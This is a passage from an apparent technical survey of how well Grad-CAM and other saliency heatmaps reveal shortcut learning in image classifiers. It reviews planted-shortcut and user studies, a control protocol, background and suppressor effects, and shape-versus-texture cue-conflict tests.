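| Tag, false alarm against the ideal | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |

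When a network relied on the tag, all four methods put heat on it. Guided backpropagation scored best on this measure, but it works much like an edge detector, and a printed tag has many edges. It also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. The other methods did too. For dog breeds, their maps matched the ideal at 0.71 to 0.79 when the network used the tag and at 0.73 to 0.77 when it didn't. By this measure, heat on the tag was almost no evidence that a network relied on it. Grad-CAM did much better in Birchfield's negative control, though that was a much simpler task with a different measure.

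With blur, the known-signal values are low for every method, so the maps would not have confirmed the shortcut even for someone who suspected it. A perfect map would not have helped much either, because the blur covers the background, and a reader could not tell from heat there whether the network was using the blur or the scenery.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of clean images do not reveal an unknown shortcut, but the evidence is less clear. For three of the four methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar (0.32 to 0.42 for the tag). To interpret this, one would need to know how similar the maps of two normal networks are when trained from different random starting weights. If those maps are equally dissimilar, the shortcut may not have caused the difference. In any case, someone inspecting a single network has no matching normal network to compare it with.

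### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Before the ratings, the researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the results of TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. A third set saw the training images with the most influence on a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

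| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV results | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The maps seem to have made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The warning did not change the SmoothGrad median. Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model, and TCAV works only if someone already knows the right concept to test.

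A difference of one point is only limited evidence. In the control group, people who received a warning rated the shortcut model higher than the normal one, which is the opposite of the expected result.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted shortcut, they used simple computer-generated shapes to train 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind to tell from a single map which kind had produced it. Then they tested it on new images and the remaining 60 networks. An accuracy of 50% would mean the classifier had found no useful information in the maps.

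| Planted shortcut | Flat shapes (dSprites) | Three-dimensional shapes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Small square | 79.9% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1% | 99.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 98.7% |

The classifier did better than chance even on images that had no planted signal and belonged to a class that never had one in training. Its accuracy was 59% to 69% for the flat shapes and at least 98% for the three-dimensional ones. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps of these images that would alert a person. They suggest that learning a shortcut for one class can change how a network extracts features from images of other classes.

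They also criticise the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a simulation, maps of pure noise scored 0.97 on the known-signal measure and ideal maps scored 1.00, while both scored above 0.99 on the unknown-signal measure. A measure is of little use if noise can score that well. But Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images, so the two teams must have computed it differently. Structural similarity depends on settings such as the assumed range of values. The simulation is a good reason to test any such measure on random maps first, but it doesn't show that the 2022 values are meaningless.

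The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because a heatmap can contain information about a shortcut that people looking at it fail to notice. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier also had a large advantage: it learned from 140 labelled networks, half of which had the shortcut it was trained to detect. A hospital with one suspicious network has no comparable set of examples. Their maps came from Integrated Gradients, which gives a value for every pixel, so it is unclear how much of this information would remain in a Grad-CAM map of 7 by 7 cells.

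### What people conclude from heatmaps

When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, they ran two studies with online workers. One tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. The other tested whether maps helped them identify the more accurate of two networks when both made the same prediction. In both studies, the workers did better with the new maps than with guided backpropagation or deconvolution.

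These studies used Guided Grad-CAM, the version that failed the randomisation checks. It shows fine detail, such as a cat's stripes, that the usual heatmap does not, so the results may not hold for ordinary Grad-CAM maps. Recognising the more accurate network is also a different task from finding a shortcut, because a network that uses a shortcut can be more accurate on the available test images.

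In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut by training a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network also correctly classified 97% of scenes with no animal in them, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The researchers computed fifteen kinds of saliency map, again without Grad-CAM, and found that the maps put weight on the background. The scores are only for this network, so they don't show how much weight a normal network's maps would put on the same backgrounds.

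Fifty-four people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part in the human part of the study. Most had some experience of machine learning. They played the role of quality testers at a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how ready the model was to be sold. In the shortcut model's training images, every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

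| Heatmap | Median for the normal model | Median for the shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

With two of the three methods, participants noticed the problem. With Integrated Gradients, however, the average rating was slightly higher for the shortcut model (3.05) than for the normal one (2.81). For every method, most participants said that the shortcut model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. Some still recommended the model, and Adebayo and colleagues describe the participants as uncertain. Participants rejected a model trained on random labels far more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. A shortcut model's predictions look right as long as the shortcut is present.

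Heatmaps did better here than in the later study of 200 people, perhaps partly because of the type of shortcut. When the heatmap highlights the scenery behind a dog, people can see that something is wrong without knowing what to look for, so the background is a comparatively favourable case for the test. But the two studies also differed in their participants and set-up, so comparing them directly is risky.

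In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary Grad-CAM on people. Their 166 participants, mostly graduates in information or communication technology, each saw one of three kinds of map for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each of twelve classes, they looked at three photographs with maps and estimated how often the network classified that class correctly. They also predicted whether it would classify each of six more photographs correctly.

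| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical metrics on which it did best, of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than users of LIME or guided backpropagation. For single photographs, they did significantly better than LIME users but not guided backpropagation users. Guided backpropagation scored best on the metrics, which included tests of faithfulness and the object share. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups, so participants' opinions of a map did not show how much it helped them.

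The advantage was small, and guessing would have given an error rate of 50% on the single photographs. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show how much any of the maps helped. Kares and colleagues also point out that they laid the Grad-CAM maps over the original photograph but showed the guided backpropagation maps without it. This may have made Grad-CAM easier to use. The participants did not have to find a shortcut, so the study doesn't show that Grad-CAM would help them find one.

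### How to run the controls

Anyone who wants to use Grad-CAM to look for a shortcut can first find out whether it would detect a similar one in the same kind of network:

1. **Choose a realistic marker.** Give it about the size, contrast and position of the suspected shortcut. A large white square shows little about whether the maps would reveal a faint hospital tag.
2. **Train three sets of networks.** In the first set, put the marker on one class only. In the second, put it on the same fraction of images in every class, so that the networks see it but can't use it to predict the label. Leave it out of the third. Use the real model's architecture and training settings, with several random starts for each set.
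3. **Check what the networks learned.** Add the marker to clean test images and compute the spurious score. Keep networks from the first set if they score above 0.85 and from the other two if they score below 0.1.
4. **Fix the settings before looking at any maps.** Choose the layer, the class and the method of scaling, and use them for every network. Compute HiResCAM maps as well if the network does not end in global average pooling.
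5. **Measure the heat on the marker's position.** Do this for marked and clean versions of the same images. Record how often the peak falls there and what share of the heat does, and compare both with the marker's share of the image area. Count blank maps separately.
6. **Compare the networks on marked images.** The table shows how to interpret the result.
7. **Make the marker harder to find.** Shrink it, dim it or put it on only 80% of the class, and repeat the spurious score each time. This shows how small or weak a shortcut can be before the maps miss it.
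8. **Test the readers too.** Mix maps from all three sets, and ask colleagues who don't know about the marker which networks they would reject. Include some maps of clean images, since the real test images may not contain the shortcut.

| Heat on the marker, networks that use it | Heat on the marker, other networks | What follows for the real model |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Heat on a similar feature is good evidence that the model uses it |
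| High | High | Heat on a similar feature may be a false alarm |
| Low | Low | A lack of heat does not rule out a similar shortcut |

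## When heat on the background is not a fault

A network may not be faulty even if a map correctly shows that it uses the background. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that a healthy classifier has most of its heat on the object. They used German traffic signs because some usually appear in certain surroundings, such as wildlife warnings on country roads and signs warning of children in towns.

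### Six sets of traffic signs

The researchers generated their images by computer so that they could change only the background. They made six datasets of the same 82 signs, with 500 training images and 600 test images per sign. In three of the datasets, the background matches the sign's most likely surroundings. In the other three, they picked it at random from the same pool of 70 urban and 70 natural scenes. Each group of three has one dataset with the camera facing the sign, one with moderate variation in camera angle and one with high variation.

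On each dataset, Sielemann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. They then computed Grad-CAM maps for 16,400 frontal test images with matching backgrounds. The table gives the average percentage of the heat that fell on the sign:

| Network | Camera angles in training | Random backgrounds in training | Matching backgrounds in training | Difference |
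|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | frontal | 54.66 | 58.73 | +4.07 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | medium | 62.69 | 58.81 | −3.88 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | high | 56.09 | 51.09 | −5.00 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | frontal | 81.53 | 68.69 | −12.84 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | medium | 81.62 | 70.08 | −11.54 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | high | 84.40 | 76.66 | −7.74 |
| ResNet-50 | frontal | 91.85 | 90.42 | −1.43 |
| ResNet-50 | medium | 91.45 | 92.01 | +0.56 |
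| ResNet-50 | high | 92.02 | 91.64 | −0.38 |

For ConvNeXt-Tiny, more of the heat fell on the background when the background carried information about the sign, as one would expect. ResNet-50 barely changed, and for ConvNeXt-Small less of the heat fell on the background in the frontal images. The 95% confidence intervals are narrow, at most 0.7 points either way, but they cover only the variation between images, and each percentage comes from a single trained network. ConvNeXt-Small's share of heat on the background varied by eight points across the three datasets with random backgrounds, in no consistent order, so differences of four or five points may be due to chance in training. The shift for ConvNeXt-Tiny is more convincing because it is larger and occurs at all three camera settings.

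The choice of network mattered far more than the backgrounds. Someone who required 75% of the heat to be on the sign would have accepted every ResNet-50 and rejected every ConvNeXt-Small. Yet all the networks were more than 99% accurate on every test set they were scored on. These are the accuracies for the frontal datasets, averaged over three training runs:

| Network | Backgrounds in training | Tested on random backgrounds | Tested on matching backgrounds |
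|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | random | 99.83% | 99.88% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | matching | 99.80% | 99.89% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | random | 99.80% | 99.85% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | matching | 99.75% | 99.86% |
| ResNet-50 | random | 99.77% | 99.81% |
| ResNet-50 | matching | 99.74% | 99.83% |

ConvNeXt-Small had the least heat on the sign and was the most accurate of the three models. Training ConvNeXt-Tiny on matching backgrounds moved 13 points of heat off the sign. Its accuracy on random backgrounds fell by 0.05 points, or about 25 of the 49,200 test images, and it classified about five more images correctly when the backgrounds matched.

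The other networks showed the same pattern, with a small gain on matching backgrounds and a small loss on random ones. Sielemann and colleagues report that the gain is significant (p = 0.0001). Their test overstates the certainty because it treats two saved versions of the network from each training run as separate evidence, but the direction of the effect was very consistent.

The study shows that a classifier can have a lot of heat on the background and still work very well, but not that such heat is usually harmless. The background could only suggest town or country, which does little to narrow down 82 signs, and the signs were nearly always readable. Neither using the background nor changing it could therefore affect the networks' accuracy much.

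### Seeing the edge of an object

The object's outline is one harmless cause of heat on the background. To detect that a sign is triangular, a network has to locate the sign's edges, and an edge filter needs pixels from both sides of an edge.

Sielemann and colleagues tested this by training networks on signs of a single shape, for which the outline is no help in telling the signs apart. For this experiment they used Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP, instead of Grad-CAM. The percentages of positive importance on the sign for ConvNeXt-Small were:

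| Signs tested | Trained on all 82 signs | Trained on this shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | 64.66 | 68.85 |
| Triangular | 58.25 | 65.65 |
| Rectangular | 72.24 | 75.28 |

The share on the sign rose for every shape and all three networks, by 2.7 to 8.0 points. By the same measure, matching backgrounds changed ConvNeXt-Small's share by at most 2.1 points for circular signs, 3.5 for triangular signs and 1.8 for rectangular ones, each less than the rise for that shape in the table. The set of signs the network had to tell apart therefore affected its use of the background more than matching backgrounds did. But the single-shape networks also had to learn only 25 signs instead of 82. A network trained on 25 signs of mixed shapes would show how much of the change was due to the outline.

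It helps to measure the heat in a narrow band around the object separately from the rest of the background, because heat in that band may come from the object's outline or from the coarse grid. Those causes don't explain heat far from the object.

An empty spot can also be informative, as the missing white square may have been. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) set a task in which images of one class have a T-shaped block near the top left and images of the other have an L-shaped block near the bottom right. They count heat in either place as correct, since a missing block also identifies the class.

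### When the surroundings are real evidence

The rest of the scene can also help identify an object. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) separated ImageNet photographs into objects and backgrounds and tested 35 models on them. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points when the object stood alone on a plain or noisy background. When the researchers removed the object and filled the gap, six representative models still named the missing object in 13.3% of images on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one.

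A model that ignored backgrounds would therefore lose useful information, at least as long as objects keep appearing in their usual places. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, give the example of a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow might suggest a snow leopard. They also compared ConvNeXt-Tiny networks that used the whole photograph with networks trained and tested on a box around the object:

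| Task | Whole photograph | Box around the object |
|---|---|---|
| Fungus species (FungiTastic) | 47.57% | 44.96% |
| Dog breeds (Stanford Dogs) | 72.42% | 77.51% |
| Dog breeds with changed backgrounds (Spawrious) | 37.91% | 94.31% |

The surroundings helped classifiers identify fungi. Janouskova and colleagues suggest this is because species grow in particular conditions and often near others of their kind, although their bounding boxes also fitted the fungi less well. In Spawrious, each dog breed has its own type of background in training, and the test images change the pairing. A fungus classifier with heat on the forest floor might therefore be using good evidence, while similar heat in a dog classifier could explain why it fails on those images.

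Cropping also makes the object larger, so not all of the gain comes from removing the background. On ObjectNet, a test set with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, cropping to boxes around the objects raised an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy from 25.7% to 39.3%. Cropping to the centre of each photograph raised it to 37.5%.

*Spawrious* (2023), the paper that introduced the dog dataset, points out that people use context too. It proposes that a background feature is harmful when it is enough to make the classifier predict a class even though the object is absent. This standard is sensible for a wildlife camera, which may photograph a lot of empty scenery, but matters less for an app that people point at a mushroom they have already found.

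### Using the background to remove noise

A network can also use a background feature that has no relation to the label at all. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable if it helps a model remove noise from another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example with two measurements:

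$$x_1 = z + \eta \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

Here $z$ is the label and $\eta$ is noise. A model that used only $x_2$ could do no better than chance. But $x_1 - x_2 = z$, so a model that subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$ is always right. The best model gives $x_2$ as much weight as $x_1$, with the opposite sign.

A translucent watermark can play this role in a photograph. Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs, and its last convolutional layer has two channels. One channel measures the brightness of the animal and the other the brightness of the background, and each is zero outside the region it measures. Cats have a brightness of 3, dogs 1 and the background 0. Half of the photographs of each animal have a watermark, which adds 3 to both measurements.

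| Photograph | Animal channel | Background channel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cat with watermark | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog with watermark | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The animal channel is not enough by itself, because a dog with a watermark is brighter than a cat without one. The difference between the channels always gives the right answer. The network can therefore use these two scores:

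$$y^{cat} = \text{animal} - \text{background} - 2$$

$$y^{dog} = 2 - \text{animal} + \text{background}$$

For the dog with the watermark, the animal channel contributes −4 to the "dog" score and the background channel contributes 3. Grad-CAM gives the animal channel a negative weight, so the map is negative on the animal and ReLU sets it to zero there. This leaves all the heat in the "dog" map on the background. For the cat with the watermark, the animal channel contributes 6 to the "cat" score and the background channel contributes −3, so all the heat is on the animal. The maps make this flawless classifier look as if it uses the background for dogs and the animal for cats.

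The map for "dog" is faithful because the network did use the background. Erasing the watermark from the background but not from the dog would lower the "dog" score from 1 to −2, and the network would classify the image as "cat". Covering a region can therefore confirm that the network uses it without showing that the network has learned a shortcut. Wilming and colleagues prove that two standard checks, removing a feature and shuffling its values between images, can also assign importance to a suppressor.

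A suppressor differs from a shortcut in its relation to the label, which has to be determined from the data. In the example, the watermark is equally common on cats and dogs, so it cannot reveal the label. Removing the watermark from the whole photograph would leave the scores unchanged. The network could still misclassify new photographs in which the watermark covers only the background.

Real suppressors are likely to be less tidy. Clark and colleagues suggest that a network could use the background to judge the lighting and correct the object's brightness. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give two more examples in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024): weather, and objects that partly cover the target. They argue that experts cannot simply accept or reject a model based on whether the highlighted features match their expectations.

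It is harder to show how often suppressors cause heat on the background. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues placed block shapes on random noise and smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels became similar. Pixels beside a shape could then help a network estimate the noise on top of it. In most cases, the maps became worse at marking the shape, which the researchers attribute to suppressors. But in the task with the clearest effect, they also made the shape fainter on the smoothed noise, giving it a weight of 0.375 in the image instead of 0.575, which may account for some of the difference.

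*Feature salience* compared two sets of networks. One was trained on images with a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, and the other on images with the watermark on half of each. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher dog score than a random cat. The first set's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on both animals, while the second set's stayed at about 0.89 in every test.

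The heatmaps hardly reflected whether the network had learned the watermark as a shortcut. That explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in how much importance the watermarked area received, while the presence of a watermark in the image explained 61% to 70%. The five methods tested did not include Grad-CAM, which separated the two kinds of network in Birchfield's simpler experiment with a white square.

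### When heat on the object is misleading

The opposite mistake is to trust a model because its heat is on the object. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a network trained on handwritten digits in which every digit had its own colour. The network scored 100% on the training images but 23% on test images with different colours. In the paper's Grad-CAM map for a zero that the network labelled a nine, the heat covers the zero, where a person would want it, but the zero has the colour of the nines in the training set.

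Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *TextCAM* that a map can reveal little about such a mistake. They attached two final layers to the same frozen network, one trained to tell cubes from balls and the other to tell red from blue. For a blue cube and a red ball, the Grad-CAM maps from the two layers were nearly identical, with the heat on the object. If the task was to recognise shapes, a model that used only colour would pass the object-or-background test as easily as one that used shape. The shortcut in the doctor and nurse classifier was also on the person.

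Medical images have shortcuts like this too. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists the drain as a known shortcut for classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Researchers still use it as a test case. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), for example, builds training sets in which 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung have a drain.

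*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) shows maps from a vision transformer, made with a method other than Grad-CAM. Some highlight the collapsed area and others highlight the chest tube. Both kinds would count as correct if they were checked against an outline of the whole chest. Checking them against an outline of the collapsed area could tell the two kinds apart, but only if the map's cells were small enough.

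Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether models generalise better when their heat lies inside an expert's mask. In one experiment, networks had to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training set, 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia were taken from one direction (front to back or back to front), and in the test set 90% were taken from the other. The researchers tried several training methods meant to make a network ignore everything outside the mask. ActDiff rewards it for computing the same features when the pixels outside the mask are shuffled, and GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask. The overlap figures are for Integrated Gradients maps:

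| Training | AUC | Overlap with the expert's mask (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, direction unrelated to pneumonia | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, direction correlated with pneumonia | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| ActDiff, direction correlated with pneumonia | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask, direction correlated with pneumonia | 0.49 | 0.08 |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the ordinary network did much worse than chance once the correlation reversed. ActDiff recovered most of the lost performance, although its overlap with the mask was even lower. GradMask had more overlap but did no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues suggest that confounding features inside the mask may explain some of these results. They also caution that they used small datasets and extreme shifts between training and testing. All the overlaps were low, even for the network with no shortcut to learn, so small differences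 between them mean little.

### Questions about the intended use

Whether background use is a problem depends on what the model is for. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how researchers decide that a model shouldn't learn a correlation. They found four standards: whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a person would use it, and whether it causes harm. These standards can conflict. For example, chest drains may appear with collapsed lungs in every hospital, so the correlation would hold on new data, but it doesn't help find patients who haven't been treated yet.

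For a particular deployment, the following questions matter most:

1. Will the background have the same relation to the label where the model is used? Traffic regulations keep many signs in their usual surroundings, but a metal token that marks one hospital's X-rays will be missing or mean something else at the next.
2. Does the background help with the cases that people need the model for? A classifier for collapsed lungs should be scored on patients without a drain, even if they are a minority in the test set.
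3. What happens when the object and the background disagree? The accuracy on such images matters more than the average, as does the cost of a mistake. Confusing two mushrooms is harmless in a photo album and dangerous in a kitchen.
4. Will the model see scenes without the object? If so, it needs a way to answer "none of these", and the test set should include empty scenes.
5. Would using this cue be unfair even if it were accurate? If most nurses in a hospital are women, gender predicts the job quite well, but a staff directory that labels people this way would still get the same minority wrong again and again.

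## Images that set shape against texture

A heatmap cannot show whether a classifier follows shape or texture, so researchers test this with cue-conflict images. These combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A network that labels this image "cat" rather than "elephant" has followed the shape instead of the texture. The best-known set comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), where CNN stands for convolutional neural network.

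### How the images are made and scored

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and clock. They also collected 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was usually a close-up of skin or fur. For a man-made object, it was often a picture filled with copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. The four networks in the study classified all of these images correctly.

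Style transfer then combined an object with a texture. It adjusts the pixels of an image until the image meets two targets inside a trained network. The feature maps the network produces for the image must resemble those for the object photograph at each position, which preserves the contours. Pairs of channels must also respond together as often as they do for the texture photograph. This second target is averaged over all positions, so the texture spreads across the whole image.

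The set has 1,280 images, five for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture. The researchers left out of the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The researchers mapped the networks' thousand ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories.

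The usual score is the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{shape}}{n_{shape} + n_{texture}}$$

Here $n_{shape}$ is the number of answers that match the shape, and $n_{texture}$ is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

In a control experiment, people still showed a substantial shape bias when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shape and name the texture.

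The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the class, and the network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. They concluded that the texture bias comes from the ImageNet training data, not from the network's design.

### What the ratio hides

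Suppose two models each classify 100 cue-conflict images. The first gives 8 shape answers, 12 texture answers and 80 answers that match neither. The second gives 36 shape answers, 54 texture answers and 10 that match neither. Both have a shape bias of 0.4 (8/20 and 36/90), but the second model gave the shape answer 4.5 times as often.

The ratio can also rise while a model gets no better at recognising shapes. If the second model's texture answers fell from 54 to 24 and its shape answers stayed at 36, its shape bias would rise to 0.6.

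Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured a real case of this in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A ResNet-50 trained to withstand strong adversarial noise had a shape bias of 0.74, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary ResNet-50. But on a separate test with plain contour drawings, where a perfect score is 1, it scored 0.43 and the ordinary network scored 0.56, so by this measure it was worse at recognising shapes. Reports of shape bias should therefore also give the numbers of shape and texture answers.

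### Texture on the background

Style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, which is the most important fact about these images for heatmaps. In the image of a cat with elephant skin, the skin texture fills the whole picture, while the cat's shape occupies only part of it.

With global average pooling, this extra texture adds to the score. Suppose the cat covers 12 of the 49 cells in a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell with elephant texture adds 1 to the "elephant" score, and each cell on the cat adds 2 to the "cat" score.

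| Where the texture is | "Cat" score | "Elephant" score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 24 | 49 | elephant |
| Cat only | 24 | 12 | cat |

The network is the same in both rows. On the cat, shape always counts for twice as much as texture, but the background outweighs it. A Grad-CAM map for "elephant" on the first image would have 37/49 (76%) of its heat outside the cat, and the map would be accurate, because most of the elephant skin is there. Object share therefore means something different on these images than on ordinary photographs. So does scattered heat, which people often take as a sign that a network lacks shape features.

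Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested how much the background matters. They took the original cue-conflict images and an ordinary ResNet-50, kept the scoring the same, and changed only the images. The last two columns of the table follow from the two before them:

| Change to the images | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue | Shape answers, of all images | Texture answers, of all images |
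|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% | 52% |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 58.8% | 32% | 26% |
| White behind the object | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% | 7% |
| White, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% | 5% |

With a white background, the same network gave mostly shape answers instead of mostly texture answers. The number of shape answers tripled, so the ratio of shape to texture answers did not rise only because texture answers disappeared. A white background also makes the outline stand out, which could account for some of the gain. But the network still gave more shape answers than texture answers when the background was a landscape rather than blank.

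According to Wolff and Wolff, shrinking the object favours shape over texture even more, because the area of texture shrinks faster than the length of the contours. The last row shows again that the ratio does not measure how many shapes the network recognises. Reducing the object from 50% to 25% raised the shape bias slightly, although the network recognised fewer shapes.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background to white in steps. They tested the networks with a method psychologists use with children, comparing an image with one that shares its shape and another that shares its texture. They counted a shape decision when the network's internal features were more similar for the pair with the same shape. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 made shape decisions in 2% of comparisons with the full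 background and in slightly more than half with a white one. Vision transformers reached 70% to 80%.

An untrained ResNet-50 also chose shape most of the time, so the method itself may favor shape. The two images with the same shape came from the same photograph, with the object in the same position, so overlapping pixels alone could make them similar. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, and all the models still chose shape more than half the time. They also repeated the fading experiment using the original scoring for the networks trained on labels and found a very similar pattern.

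Removing the background does not always produce a shape bias, however. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled silhouettes of objects with the texture of other objects, and Geirhos and colleagues did the same on a white background as a control. In the control, the networks' texture bias became weaker but did not disappear. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to the contours inside the object, such as the edges of a cat's eyes and legs. Style transfer preserves many of these, while a filled silhouette has only the outer edge. Whether the same network favors shape or texture thus depends on how much of each the image contains.

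### Whether both cues are recognisable

A fair comparison also requires two cues that are recognisable and distinct. This is hard to achieve with the rows of bottles, because each small bottle in the "texture" has an outline, and a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the shape of one of them. Kim and colleagues found signs across the set that shape information had leaked into the textures. The categories that networks recognised well from the transferred textures tended to be ones that they also recognised from pure shape images.

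They then asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time, so some of the human preference for shape may come from textures that people could not identify. Convolutional networks showed the opposite imbalance. When all thousand ImageNet classes counted as possible answers, their predictions matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%, on average.

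To avoid both problems, Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 images that show shape and texture separately. Ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, appear as white contours on black. Ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries, appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. People correctly named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, compared with 46% and 63% for convolutional networks.

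The score for each cue is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct class, so a correct first guess earns 1 and a correct second guess 0.5. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, which shows that it can recognise both kinds of cue. The scores do not show which cue it follows when the two disagree, because the shapes and textures belong to different classes and never compete in one image. Kim and colleagues reply that a preference means little if the network could not recognise one of the cues.

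The balance between shape and texture also depends on the choice of classes. With classes that had no clearly distinctive shape or texture, the training methods meant to encourage shape no longer produced a significant shape preference.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to testing networks with images that set shape against texture, because a network may follow the more conspicuous cue in an odd image without depending on it in ordinary photographs. They also point out that the people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

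Their alternative is cue suppression, which weakens one cue in an ordinary photograph and measures how much accuracy remains. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names. The researchers changed the photographs in four ways:

- **Overall shape:** cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffle the pieces.
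- **Local shape:** do the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel.
- **Texture:** smooth the surfaces with a filter that keeps strong edges.
- **Colour:** convert the photograph to greyscale.

The table gives the accuracy on the changed photographs as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals:

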